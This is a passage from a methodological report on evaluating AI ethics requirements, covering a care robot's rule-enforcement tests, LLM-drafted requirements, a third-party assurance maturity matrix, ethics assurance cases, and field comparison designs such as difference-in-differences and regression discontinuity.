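To test the enforcement program, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases by assigning random values to the conditions in the rules. For each case, they generated the obligation the rules required. The program chose the expected obligation every time.

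The system was also fast, taking 76.1 milliseconds on average, and at most 104, to send the robot an obligation after conditions changed. The rule engine itself took under 2 milliseconds on average. In a further 5,500 tests on artificial rule sets of up to 1,200 clauses, the engine's time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. This should rarely matter in practice, since the engine took 3 milliseconds for artificial rule sets about as large as the robot's and 15 for sets about as large as one written for self-driving cars.

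The 750 matches are good evidence that the program applies the rules as defined. If failures were random, 750 successes in a row would imply with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 250 such cases would fail. But this verification could not reveal a bad rule, because the expected answers came from the same rules and order of priority as the program's answers. For example, the expected answer for a patient who has completed every repetition and hurt a shoulder is to show the next exercise, so a program that does this passes the test.

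Validation would require expected answers from another source. Physiotherapists and nurses who had not seen the rules could read short descriptions of situations and write down what the robot should do. If each exception is counted as either true or false, the nine rules produce at most 36 combinations, and some of these are impossible, such as a patient who is in REM sleep but not asleep. Clinicians could go through all of them in a day. Each disagreement with the program would point to either a questionable rule or a question on which clinicians differ.

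The tests also left out the robot's perception. De Sanctis and colleagues ran them on a small wheeled robot with simulated conditions, partly so that its sensors would not influence the results. In a real centre, the enforcement program would depend on what the sensors detect. For example, the exercise rule alerts a nurse only if four conditions are true. If the robot recognised each one correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right only 81% of the time (0.95⁴), however well the enforcement program worked.

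The team demonstrated the approach on a real humanoid robot, which displayed exercises and asked how the user wanted to continue. The demonstration covered only the exercise rule and left out time limits such as the one-minute rest. The study reports no trial with patients, so it gives no evidence of whether they would feel respected, supported or nagged.

### How would anyone know that a rule is missing?

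De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not cover every ethically relevant situation. Yet their definitions assume that the rule set is complete, and class the robot's situation as "ethics-respectful" whenever no rule is triggered. This makes gaps hard to notice, because if a necessary rule is missing, the program does nothing and produces the same log as when all is well.

Software can find some gaps in rules. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, built a tool that checks rule sets for conflicts, redundant rules, excessive restrictions and insufficiency. A rule set is insufficient if a sequence of events can follow every rule and still include behaviour that people have listed as undesirable. In nine case studies, teams used the tool on 233 rules and dealt with 62 problems. The teams included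 an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist. Their expertise was much broader than in the care robot study, but they were all also authors of the paper.

Calinescu and colleagues give an example of a dangerous rule that such a tool can detect. A home-care robot calls for emergency support when it finds someone on the floor, but must not call if the person does not agree. An unconscious person cannot agree, so the robot would never call for the people who need help most. The remedy was to apply the exception only to people who respond, which meant giving the robot a way to check, such as asking "Are you okay?"

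The tool could find this problem because the robot's stated purpose included calling for help in such cases. It could also find the gap in the exercise rule if someone listed "the robot shows another exercise to an injured patient" as undesirable. It cannot identify concerns that nobody has thought of. Calinescu and colleagues recognise that researchers have no agreed way to decide when a rule set is sufficient. They cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance.

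De Sanctis and colleagues followed a method that ends when reviewers raise no new concerns. Their last expert suggested only minor changes. This could mean that the rules were nearly complete, or equally that a fourth computer scientist had little to add to the comments of three others.

Independent reviews would allow a rough estimate of what remains. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 missing situations and another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12. If that reviewer finds half of all missing situations, the total is about 20:

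estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the two reviewers found 16 different situations, so about four remain to be found. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The estimate will be too low if the reviewers have similar backgrounds, because they will tend to find and overlook the same things. Even this rough estimate is impossible for the care robot study, because the team revised the rules as the reviews went on, and later experts had no reason to report gaps the team had already closed. The revisions probably produced better rules, but they removed the overlap between experts' findings that an estimate requires.

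Using the robot would reveal further gaps in the rules. A centre could record each time staff overrode the robot or a patient complained, and check whether a rule had applied. It could also have a nurse review a random sample of moments when no rule was triggered, much as a chatbot's operator can sample conversations. Being able to replace rules quickly would then let staff close a gap soon after finding it.

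### Asking language models

Instead of interviewing more people, researchers can have language models propose requirements. The study by Yamani and colleagues, mentioned earlier, tested this on a program that detects fake reviews written in Arabic and an app that translates Saudi Sign Language into text. For each system, the researchers interviewed one person who had worked on it for one to three years, and used a deck of ethics cards to draw up a list of requirements. They then checked how many of these requirements also appeared in the models' drafts.

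The researchers compared two ways of drafting ethics requirements with a model. In the first, they gave the model a single prompt. In the second, they gave four copies of the model different roles: one wrote requirements, one checked their quality, one criticised them as an ethics advocate, and one documented the result.

| | Fake-review detector | Sign-language app | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements from the interview | 8 | 13 | 21 |
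| Covered by the single prompt | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Covered by the four agents | 7 | 7 | 14 |

Both methods covered two-thirds of the interview requirements. Yamani and colleagues conclude that the agents did better, with 81% against 75%, but those figures count a requirement several times if several items in a draft matched it. The agents' real advantage was that they contributed 16 relevant requirements that appeared neither in the interviews nor in the single-prompt drafts, such as an incident response plan, while the single prompt contributed five. The agents' requirements were also easier to test. For example, they named specific encryption standards, while the single-prompt requirements only called for encryption.

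Both methods missed some basic requirements, such as having people who appeared in the sign-language training videos sign a consent form and having the app log its mistranslations. They also missed a rule to ignore expressions whose meaning differs between Arabic dialects, which would take detailed knowledge of the task to write.

The drafts were also unreliable. One single-prompt draft for the sign-language app included a requirement for training videos of women wearing hijabs and niqabs, a culturally specific point that a general checklist might overlook. This requirement did not appear when the researchers repeated the prompt, nor in the four agents' output. The reported coverage comes from one run per system, so another run might have produced noticeably different figures. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and newer models might do better.

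The study has the same problem with completeness as the care robot study. Each reference list came from one person in a 30- to 40-minute interview. Yamani and colleagues acknowledge that the lists may be incomplete, and the models' relevant additions suggest that they were. Coverage therefore measures agreement with one person's list, and a draft that covered all 21 requirements could still have missed something important. The interviews and prompts also concentrated on transparency, fairness and data. Many of the care robot's rules concern autonomy, dignity and physical harm, so the results provide little evidence of how well a model would find gaps in those rules.

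The four SLEEC experts reviewed existing rules and could explain their objections, which revealed the dispute over consent. By contrast, the models produced a draft within minutes from a short description of a system. This makes them useful for preparing an interview, since an expert can quickly reject a poor suggestion and may think of a better one while doing so.

Language models are less likely to make up for a narrow choice of reviewers. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) compared the values of 23 models with those of AI practitioners and of a sample representative of the US population. The models' stated values did not always match the requirements they prioritized. Their values were also generally closer to those of the practitioners than to those of the US sample, so a model added to a panel of four computer scientists might share many of the panel's assumptions. For the care robot, interviews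 with a nurse and a few patients would probably reveal more.

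## A document tagger and a housing tool: testing an assurance method

Evaluation methods need evidence that they work, because a checklist, panel or audit takes up staff time and can create false confidence if it misses serious problems. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University present a method for assessing AI systems, which they tried on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. Their five requirements for such a method include evidence of usability and effectiveness. The trials provide some evidence of usability but very little of effectiveness.

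The method is for third-party assessors from outside the team that designs, builds and runs the system. Kim and colleagues borrow the word "assurance" from business accounting, where an audit checks a company's statements, and assurance also examines how the company produces them. Unlike AstraZeneca's process audit, this method rates both a system's process and its outcomes.

### The four parts of the method

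The assessor starts with a responsibility matrix that lists six groups of people (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities) against the stages of a system's life, from deciding whether it is worth building to monitoring it in use. The assessor fills in how involved each group should be at each stage. Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank because the right answer varies between systems. But the assessor later scores a team partly on whether people's involvement matched the matrix, so two assessors who fill it in differently could give the same team different scores.

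The second part is a set of interview questions for each group. Assessors ask leaders what would cause them to shut the system down, developers how the model performs for different groups, and end users how they use its output to make decisions. They ask members of affected communities how the model could affect them. Assessors also collect data, code, models and documents.

They then score the system on a maturity matrix, a table that describes several levels of practice so that an organisation can find its own level and see what the next one requires. Such matrices are common in industry. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023) rates an organisation on 24 dimensions and is based on interviews and focus groups with more than 90 specialists and practitioners. The Carnegie Mellon matrix instead rates a single system on 41 topics, scoring each separately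 for process and outcome, which makes 82 ratings. In the method's report template, DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*, the process ratings are based on interviews and the outcome ratings on data, documents and other materials.

One of the topics is organisational feasibility, or how well a system fits the way people already work:

| Level | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lagging | The team has not considered how people do the task today or how the system would fit in | The existing way of working is better in every relevant respect |
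| 2. Basic | The team has considered how people do the task today and taken some steps to understand the organisation's practices | The system fits some existing practices, but requires major changes and does not fit in well |
| 3. Intermediate | The team has approval for how the system will fit in or change existing work, with some room for improvement | The system fits most existing practices and, despite major changes, still fits in overall |
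| 4. Industry-leading | The team has approval for how the system will fit in or change existing work | The system fits existing practices and the business model |

Kim and colleagues do not publish ratings for either trial, but the document tagger can show how the row works. Its team had not adequately consulted the future users at the start. Its process would probably count as basic if the team had at least studied how staff tagged documents, and as lagging if not. An outcome rating would need different evidence, such as how long staff took to tag documents with and without the tool. The report's recommendation would then come from the next level up. A team at the basic level, for example, would have to get approval for how the tool would change people's work.

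Scoring process and outcome separately is sensible, since careful preparation can still lead to poor results, as it did with Amsterdam's welfare model. But the wording leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment. In the process column, the intermediate and industry-leading levels differ only in whether there is "some room for improvement", and an assessor could find some in almost any project. The Norwegian assessors used a similarly loose scale, and their ratings of one recommender's transparency ranged from 0 to 4. Kim and colleagues do not report inter-rater reliability for their matrix.

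The matrix also measures general good practice more than compliance with any particular ethics requirement. Its topics include harms, legal and ethical compliance, and effects on people outside the organisation, but Kim and colleagues wrote them to suit any AI system. An assessor of the housing tool would still need a criterion from elsewhere to decide how large a difference in errors between groups is acceptable.

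### A grade that depends on the lowest score

The last part of the method is a report that grades each stage of the system's life and the system as a whole:

| Grade | Meaning | When a stage receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inadequate access to perform the evaluation | The assessor cannot rate some topic for lack of access |
| 2 | Below baseline expectations | At least one rating is lagging |
| 3 | Meets the baseline, but without evidence of best practice | The lowest rating is basic |
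| 4 | Meets best practice | Every rating is intermediate or higher |

The overall grade is the lowest grade of any stage, so a company cannot make up for a serious failing with good paperwork elsewhere. The company also has a reason to disclose evidence, since withholding it on even one topic leads to the lowest grade. But one mistaken rating can decide the result. Suppose a system deserves at least "basic" on all 82 ratings, and an assessor wrongly marks each one as lagging 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of making none is 0.99⁸², or about 44%, so the system would receive an undeserved grade 2 more often than not. The overall grade also does not distinguish a system with one lagging rating from one with 82, so readers need the individual ratings as well.

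### What the trials found

| | Document tagger | Housing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Private firm with more than 1,000 employees | Public agency with more than 1,000 employees |
| State of the system | Already withdrawn | In testing |
| Interviewees | Four: a designer, a developer, a developer who also deployed the system, and a leader | Seven: three people who designed, developed and deployed the system, a leader, and three end users |
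| Groups not interviewed | End users and affected people | People in need of housing |

Two members of the research team applied the method. In interviews of one to two hours, they found problems that began before anyone had written code. A leader on the document tagger said it had come from the "aggressiveness" of a business that wanted to show it was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was technically feasible. The designer called the result "building something that no one was asking for". Staff received the tool poorly in testing, and the company never deployed it.

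Both projects had also lost knowledge when people left. The document tagger's leader had joined later to deal with modelling difficulties and played no part in deciding whether to build it. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and one end user found it hard to answer questions about work done long before. Kim and colleagues conclude that assurance is most valuable early, while people still remember their decisions and can easily change them.

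The same end user had wanted concrete information about the housing tool's effects but had no way to get it. This matters for monitoring because someone who uses a tool to help allocate housing may notice an odd recommendation, but cannot tell whether the tool is directing help to the right people without learning what happened to them.

These findings are plausible but weak evidence that the method is good at finding problems. The document tagger had already failed, so its staff knew what had gone wrong, and an interviewer without the matrix might have heard the same story. Kim and colleagues also designed the matrix from the first set of interviews and then applied it to the same system, so only the housing trial tested a method that already existed. They argue that early assurance would have made the tagger's failure less damaging. That may be true, but managers who were eager to show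 progress on AI might have ignored the warning.

The trials also left much of the method untested. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not collect evidence of the systems' outcomes, such as the data used, the models' recorded performance or the documentation. The outcome ratings depend on this evidence, so both systems would have received grade 1, for inadequate access, under the method's rules.

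A fairer test of whether the method finds problems would use a system with known flaws. Some assessors would examine it with the method and others without it. Both groups would have equal time and access, and neither would know the flaws in advance. The test would take weeks instead of years and also show how closely assessors agree.

### What the experts expected

Kim and colleagues also interviewed experts in assurance, auditing or governance. The paper's abstract reports six expert interviews, but its method section describes only two, with a data scientist and a director who each worked at a large financial services company. The researchers recruited experts through their professional network and by asking contacts to suggest others. Each 90-minute interview included a roughly ten-minute presentation of the method.

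The experts thought the method covered the right people and stages, and that professional assessors could easily learn it. They expected it to make organisations more open about their AI systems, and one said it would be "very impactful" if the whole industry adopted it. But one thought the definitions of designers and deployers might be too broad, and the other warned that the method would need updating as AI development changed.

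The experts' opinions were informed, but they had only heard the method described and had not used it. They also predicted how usable it would be only for assessors. In the housing trial, an end user struggled with the questions because they were so different from how that person usually thought about the work. The same person doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions. Experts in finance would have had little reason to foresee these difficulties.

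Companies may also be unwilling to submit to outside assessors. When Kim and colleagues asked about comparable methods, the experts could name only internal ones. The paper notes that outsiders often struggle to obtain evidence of outcomes unless the law requires companies to provide it. Cost was another concern, so participants suggested reserving the method for high-risk systems, asking people fewer questions about stages they knew little about, and replacing some interviews with emails. Emails would save time but make it harder to ask follow-up questions, which one of AstraZeneca's auditors had found especially useful.

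### The difference between expecting a method to work and showing that it does

The scoping study by Berman and colleagues helps explain why expert approval is not enough. Besides usability and effectiveness, it defines efficacy, which is whether a tool achieves its aim under ideal conditions. If a data scientist in a laboratory uses a new tool to find bias in a public dataset, the tool has shown efficacy. Back at work, the data scientist may use it to find bias in a real product, only for a manager to refuse to delay the release. The product is then no fairer, even though the tool was easy to use and gave the right answer.

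Applied to the Carnegie Mellon method, these distinctions give four separate claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Experts expect the method to work | Experts' opinions | Interviews after a short presentation |
| Assessors can use it | Outside assessors applying it to several systems | Two trials by the method's developers |
| It finds problems | A comparison with other ways of assessing the same systems | A list of problems, with no comparison |
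| Using it improves AI systems | A comparison of systems over time, with and without the method | None |

Most responsible-AI tools have no better evidence behind them. Berman and colleagues found 243 tools in late 2022, excluded 98 that did not fit their definition or were unavailable, and chose a varied sample of 27 from the rest. The 37 publications about these tools mostly reported small usability studies. Nine described workshops and seven gave worked examples, but only four directly discussed effectiveness. Because the researchers chose tools for variety, these counts don't give exact proportions for the whole field. They also read only public documents, and companies may have unpublished evaluations.

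Usability studies can make the wrong tool look better. Evaluators often ask whether a tool fits a developer's existing routine, but many responsible-AI tools are meant to interrupt that routine and make developers reconsider a decision. Participants in most studies also worked alone, although teams develop AI and an individual may not have the authority to act on a finding.

Kim and colleagues write that a real test of the method's effectiveness would be a randomised study over several years. Assessors would use the method to find problems and suggest solutions, the organisation would implement the solutions, and repeated assurance would show whether the system had improved more than it would have with another approach or with no change. They considered such a study necessary but beyond the scope of their paper.

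Even this design has a weakness if the method itself is the only measure of improvement. An organisation that has read the matrix could raise its ratings by learning to produce documents that score well, whether or not anyone benefited. A study of the housing tool should also measure something outside the matrix, such as how many eligible people the tool wrongly ranked too low to receive help.

### What researchers have found since

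Later reviews suggest that the evidence has improved only slightly. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025) found that two-thirds of responsible-AI tools include no indication of evidence for their usability or effectiveness. Kim and colleagues, some of whom worked on that review, cite the finding in later work. Some of these tools may have been tested elsewhere, but a prospective user would not learn this from the tool.

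*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published up to August 2025. It found that companies had adopted more tools and guidelines over the years, and that fairness testing and documentation had become more routine. But 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The review excluded papers that evaluated a tool without studying practitioners, so it does not count every experiment in the field. Still, it shows that researchers know much more about what practitioners say they do than about what changes their behaviour. Deng and colleagues call for research that follows organisations over longer periods.

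An experiment in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows what a comparison can add. It involved 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI. Each practitioner looked for possible harms from one of their own projects, first without help and then after reading two stories of harm, written by a language model for that project. The researchers randomly assigned each person either ordinary stories or "sticky" ones, designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one sticky story, a maintenance system neglects a rarely used lift that a disabled employee depends on.

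People who read ordinary stories spent an average of 7.5 minutes on the first task and 8.3 on the second. For those who read sticky stories, the average rose from 5.4 to 16.6 minutes. They also identified an average of 1.38 new categories of harm in the second task, compared with 0.31 in the other group. Because the stories were assigned at random, the difference between the groups is fairly good evidence that the sticky stories made people engage more, and much better evidence than a survey asking whether they liked the stories.

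The experiment still measured engagement rather than whether systems became safer, and a longer list of harms is useful only if someone acts on it. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish lasting effects, that the sample was small, and that asking participants to think aloud may have made them more engaged than they would be at work.

Their earlier fieldwork shows why this gap matters for maturity matrices. In 2023 they spent about 22 hours observing meetings at a technology organisation whose well-structured processes for responsible AI had little effect on the data scientists' work. One data scientist skipped a template's sections on fairness and validation, and one team filled in its templates afterwards only to show clients that it had complied. An assessor who relied on the finished templates might rate that team's documentation highly, even though it had not influenced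 the system.

### Ethics assurance cases

A different approach is to start with a specific claim about a system and work out what would justify believing it. Engineers in aviation and other safety-critical industries do this with assurance cases, which consist of claims, arguments and evidence like those the Fryslân panel collected. An ethics assurance case applies this structure to an ethics requirement.

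Take an invented case for a tool that shortlists job applicants:

- Claim: the tool does not disadvantage women.
- Argument: if gender does not influence the tool, changing only the name and gender on a CV should not change the result.
- Evidence: in a test with 1,000 pairs of CVs, the tool gave both versions the same result in 990.

A critic could accept the evidence in an assurance case and still reject the argument. For example, the tool might penalise career breaks, which are more common among women, and the test would miss this because both CVs in a pair contain the same break. A maturity rating of "intermediate" would not expose this weakness as clearly. The maturity matrix's fixed list of topics, however, can reveal a problem that nobody thought to make a claim about. The assurance case is the better format for checking whether a system meets one particular ethics requirement.

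Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, developed a web platform for ethics assurance cases. They derive requirements using a technique from safety engineering that starts with an unacceptable loss and works back through its possible causes. One of their examples concerns explanations:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Loss | The system cannot give users an understandable reason for its choice |
| Hazard | The system's explanation is wrong |
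| Possible cause | The data used to generate the explanation were unsuitable |
| Constraint | The system must not give a wrong explanation |
| Requirement | The system should display how faithful its explanations are |
| Verification | An algorithm calculates their faithfulness |

Faithfulness here means how well an explanation identifies the factors that influenced the result. For example, an explanation has low faithfulness if it attributes the result to an applicant's qualifications when the model mostly used their postcode.

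A strength of the example is that an evaluator can trace each requirement back to the harm it should prevent. But the requirement is weaker than the constraint above it. A system that gave wrong explanations would still satisfy the requirement if it displayed a very low faithfulness score. Zhou and Chen treat low faithfulness as a separate hazard and say the system should produce a new explanation if users are not satisfied. They set no threshold, though, and a rejected applicant would struggle to judge whether an explanation was faithful to the model.

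Zhou and Chen then applied E-LENS to an AI system that shortlists job applicants from their CVs and other documents. The users' requirements included freedom from gender bias and transparent decisions. The supplier answers some questions about the system in words, such as how it protects privacy, and others with calculations of fairness or faithfulness. Ethics validators and regulators review the answers. Accepted answers turn light green, and those that need more work turn light red. The exchange continues until the reviewers are satisfied, and then the platform produces a report.

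The recruitment case shows only how the procedure would work for one kind of system, though Zhou and Chen present it as a demonstration of effectiveness. They do not report how many applicants or reviewers took part, how large any gender gap was, or whether the supplier changed the system. The procedure has no stated way to end in rejection, so every finished case ends in approval. The answers that reviewers rejected along the way would be more informative than the approval, especially if a rejection had led the supplier to find and correct a bias. E-LENS stores suppliers' answers and reviewers' comments, but the study includes none from this case.

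## How the cases compare, and which design suits which requirement

The seven cases differ in what evaluators judged, which standard they applied and what they compared the results with. In the table below, "process" means how people built or managed a system, "output" means what the system produced, and "effect" would mean a change in people's lives.

| Case | What evaluators judged | Who judged | Criterion | Comparison | Strongest claim the design supports |
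|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's welfare model | Output | City investigators; journalists re-analysed the totals | Equal false positive share across groups | Caseworkers, but only before the live pilot | The model missed its goals in live use |
| Fryslân's grass maps | Process and output | A panel from several disciplines, with provincial staff | The EU's seven requirements and a list of rights | None that isolated the AI | The prototype had specific weaknesses to fix before wider use |
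| Norwegian recommender | Mostly process | Three researchers and the company, separately | ALTAI's ratings from 0 to 4 | The assessors with each other | One assessor's score for this system is unreliable |
| ChatGPT in sensitive conversations | Output | Clinicians whom OpenAI selected; an automated grader | OpenAI's guides to desired replies | Older models | On difficult conversations, clinicians found fewer undesired replies from the newer model |
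| AstraZeneca | Process | A professional services firm, with two researchers observing | The company's own principles | None | A large company can carry out such an audit, with identifiable obstacles |
| Care robot | Requirement list and output | Four academics; automated tests | The researchers' own rules | None | The program applies the rules as written |
| Document tagger and housing tool | Process | Two members of the team that developed the method | Maturity levels from 1 to 4 | None | Interviews based on the method can bring problems to light |

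No row in the table has "effect" in the second column. Amsterdam came closest, because its live pilot changed who faced an investigation. But the published results include only the numbers of flags and investigations, not how many residents the model kept out of debt collection, a benefit the city had projected.

The strength of each claim depends largely on the comparison behind it. Berman and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evaluation. Descriptive evaluations establish how things are, normative ones compare how things are with how they should be, and causal ones estimate what an intervention changed. The seven cases are mostly descriptive or normative. Amsterdam and OpenAI also compared a new system with an alternative, but only on output quality.

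Few evaluators had a standard that was both precise and independent. Amsterdam, OpenAI, AstraZeneca and the care robot's designers wrote the standards for their own systems. Evaluators in the other three cases used lists meant for any AI system, none of which specifies how large an error or a gap between groups is acceptable. An organisation could make a standard both precise and independent by writing a precise criterion and having outsiders approve it before anyone sees the results.

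### Four kinds of requirement

The hiring tool from the start of the report can illustrate which design suits which requirement.

| Kind of requirement | Example | Suitable design | What the design could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule on behaviour | Every rejection notice links to the request form | Tests before release and automatic checks in use | Whether the rule is a good one |
| A statistical property | The tool wrongly rejects men and women equally often | Measurement by group in live use | Why a gap exists |
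| A duty on the organisation | A recruiter with the power to reverse a rejection decides every request | Process audit and field case study | Whether the reviews lead to better decisions |
| An effect on people's lives | Qualified applicants are no longer out of work because of the tool's mistakes | Field study with a comparison | Whether the result holds elsewhere |

A single counterexample shows that a system has broken a rule on behaviour, so testers should look for difficult cases. Once the tool is in use, software can check every notice and hold back any without a link.

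A statistical property is different because no single case can violate it. One wrongly rejected woman doesn't show that women are wrongly rejected more often than men, so evaluators need many cases. These should come from live use because results on past data may not carry over. Evaluators also need to know who belongs to which group, which privacy law can make difficult. Snoek, in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, describes an audit that used a tool to look for bias without demographic data. The Dutch Executive Agency for Education had assigned risk scores to students between 2012 and 2023, and the audit covered more than 250,000 of them. The tool pointed to already known disparities between students with a non-European migration background and other students. That match is encouraging, but an evaluator who used the tool elsewhere and found an unexplained cluster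 of people would still have to work out who was in it.

Documents can provide a fair amount of evidence about duties on organisations if the criteria are specific. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), two researchers independently scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, and the paper includes a justification for each of the 480 final scores. To judge whether a company empowered its trust and safety team, they checked whether it named such a team and whether its documentation indicated adequate resources or the authority to address risks. This method allows a comparison of many companies, but a company could score well while its managers ignore the team. Researchers doing a field case study could follow several decisions and see whether the team changed any of them. Lu and colleagues suggest writing some duties into the specification itself, such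 as a team's diversity and the techniques it must use to check ethics requirements. An auditor can then check for those specific items.

Evaluating how a system affects people's lives requires estimating what would have happened without it. Public bodies can organise such research even in sensitive services. Amsterdam, for example, commissioned an experiment in its welfare system. *Naar een werkzame bijstand* (Hogeschool van Amsterdam, 2023) describes the experiment, which evaluates three kinds of guidance.

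All four designs assume that someone has already written the right requirement. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) followed a clinical project over time and identified "evaluative requirements", which let users examine an AI system's output and compare it with their own assessment. The study found that prototypes and observation were the best way to discover these requirements. Testing the system against an existing list of requirements would not have revealed that one was missing.

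### Comparison designs for the field

Suppose a city wants to know whether a screening model leads to fewer unjustified investigations than its caseworkers do.

The old and new processes could run side by side on the same applications, with only one of them deciding the outcomes. Because both would assess identical cases, differences between applicants or seasons could not explain the result. This design also needs fewer cases. Suppose caseworkers wrongly flag 160 of 1,600 applications and the model wrongly flags 192, with 128 mistakes in common. That leaves 64 mistakes made only by the model and 32 made only by the caseworkers. If both were equally prone to error, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in 500. If each process had instead handled its own 800 applications, with the same error rates of 10% and 12%, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

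Caseworkers must decide without seeing the model's score. The design takes staff time, and it cannot show the effects of a decision that nobody carries out. For example, if a chatbot drafts two replies to a person in crisis, the study cannot show the effect of the one that person never reads. The organisation should also agree in advance what staff will do if the silent process detects an urgent danger, since ignoring a credible warning to protect the study would be unethical.

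A before-and-after comparison within one office rules out lasting differences between offices, such as a poorer district, but not other changes during the same period. A second office without the model can help account for those changes. If unjustified investigations fall from 12% to 9% in the office with the model and from 13% to 11% in the other, the model's estimated effect is a drop of one percentage point, not three. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both offices would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Before-and-after figures are also misleading if an organisation acts because of an unusually bad year, since the next year would probably have been better anyway. The design is impractical if nobody recorded the old results. Switching everyone to an untested system at once is also hard to justify, because an error would harm people in every office.

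With staggered introduction, the city would bring the model into a few offices at a time, in random order. Each month, evaluators compare offices that have the model with those still waiting, so a recession or new law that affects all offices alike cannot explain the difference. This works well when an organisation plans to use a system everywhere but cannot train all its staff at once. It needs many sites and a system that stays the same throughout. Berman and colleagues point out that experiments usually assume a fixed intervention, while AI teams keep changing their software and working practices. So an office that starts in month ten might receive a different model from one that started in month one. The city also needs a rule for stopping, because it would be unethical to continue the schedule after serious harm appeared in the first offices.

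Randomly assigning individual applications rules out the most alternative explanations because, on average, it makes the groups alike even in characteristics that nobody measured. Participants can still drop out, and the model can affect results in the comparison group. For example, a caseworker who handles both kinds of application might learn from the model's output whom to suspect, then apply that to applications processed without it. Assigning whole offices reduces this second problem but provides less information, because applications within an office tend to have similar results. With 20 offices of 400 applications each, if just 1% of the variation in results lies between offices, the 8,000 applications provide only as much information as about 1,600 independent ones (8,000 divided by 1 + 399 × 0.01).

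It would be unethical to assign people at random to an option if there is already good reason to think it is worse, such as a reply to a suicidal user that clinicians consider unsafe. Equal treatment rules may also prevent a public body from assigning people at random. Random assignment is easier to defend when experts disagree about which option is better, or when places are scarce and a lottery is the fairest way to allocate them.

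A score threshold can sometimes replace a lottery. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, and applicants just above and just below that line were probably very similar. Comparing how often the two groups were paid late would estimate the effect of being flagged. This method is called regression discontinuity. But according to the Algorithm Register, staff could dismiss a flag or refer an unflagged application for investigation, so crossing the threshold changed only the probability of an investigation. Suppose it raised that probability by 60 percentage points and the rate of late payment by 6. Each additional investigation would then have raised the risk of late payment by about 10 percentage points (6 / 0.6). This result would apply only to applicants near the threshold.

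### Causal claims from a single case

Many organisations have one system and nothing to compare it with. An evaluator can still support a causal claim by working out what evidence each possible cause would have left behind, then looking for it. Social scientists call this process tracing.

Suppose a team at a drug company starts testing its model separately for men and women three months after an ethics audit. The audit may have prompted the change, but so may a new regulation, a client's request or a change of manager. If the evaluator finds that the team had scheduled the test before it heard of the audit, the audit was almost certainly not the cause. Finding no earlier plan proves little, because any of the other explanations could still be true. An email in which a developer proposes the test because an auditor asked about it would be much stronger evidence that the audit was the cause,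 since the email would probably not exist otherwise.

Rough probabilities can show how strong this evidence is. Suppose the evaluator initially puts the chance that the audit was the cause at 50%, and expects to find an email like this 60% of the time if it was and 5% of the time if it was not. Finding one raises the probability to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or 92%. Finding nothing lowers it to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95), or 30%. These inputs are only judgements, but an evaluator who writes them down before searching will find it harder to treat every result as support.

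Using several sources helps only if they are independent. Three managers who have all read the same audit report add little to each other's accounts, but a researcher can check a dated project record and an interview with a former developer against each other.

Amsterdam could use this approach to explain why its pilot produced more investigations. Lighthouse Reports suspected that a low threshold was the cause, partly because wrongful flags had become much more common relative to missed cases. If so, the saved scores should show many wrongful flags just above 0.56 and few justified ones. If the applicants had changed, their data should differ from the 2021 and 2022 data. If investigators had changed their standards, they would now judge a sample of old files differently. More than one explanation could be true.

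Further cases show how widely an explanation applies. Evaluators should choose some in which it predicts the same result and some in which it predicts a different one. For example, if the auditor's question led the first team to add the new test, a second team whose auditor asked that question should also add one, and a team whose auditor didn't ask it should be less likely to do so. A team with little time or money would be a particularly good choice, because if it added a test, that would be harder to explain in other ways.

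Vetter and colleagues included a change to the Z-Inspection process only if they could verify that it was useful in at least one other assessment. That is a sensible minimum, though four of their five systems came from health care. Data School (2025), a Utrecht group, drew its 15 FRAIA projects from public bodies that were developing, buying or deploying AI systems. This variety helps to identify recurring obstacles, but estimating how common they are would require a random sample from a full list of organisations. Some kinds of finding also apply more widely than others. Tokas and colleagues do not expect their scores for the marketplace to apply to banking or health care, but they do expect those sectors to benefit from the lessons about which expertise and documents assessors need.

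### How to set up an expert review

An organisation should list the questions it wants answered before it looks for experts. Otherwise, the experts it already knows will tend to determine the questions. Vetter and colleagues put expertise ahead of availability and recommend several people from the same field, since a general practitioner and a dermatologist may expect different things from the same tool. Their example team of 15 consists of a leader, a record-keeper, two representatives of the system's owner, three domain experts, three technical experts, two ethicists, two lawyers and one user representative. After assessing a product that was already on sale, they decided to keep outside vendors off the team and to ask owners to declare any conflicts of interest with vendors.

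Experts should rate independently before they talk if the organisation will treat their ratings as a measurement, or if junior members might defer to senior ones. Early discussion does less harm if the aim is only to collect concerns. A practical order for ratings is to start with practice examples, rate alone with written reasons, calculate agreement, discuss the largest differences, and rate again. Publishing both rounds lets readers see how much discussion changed the result.

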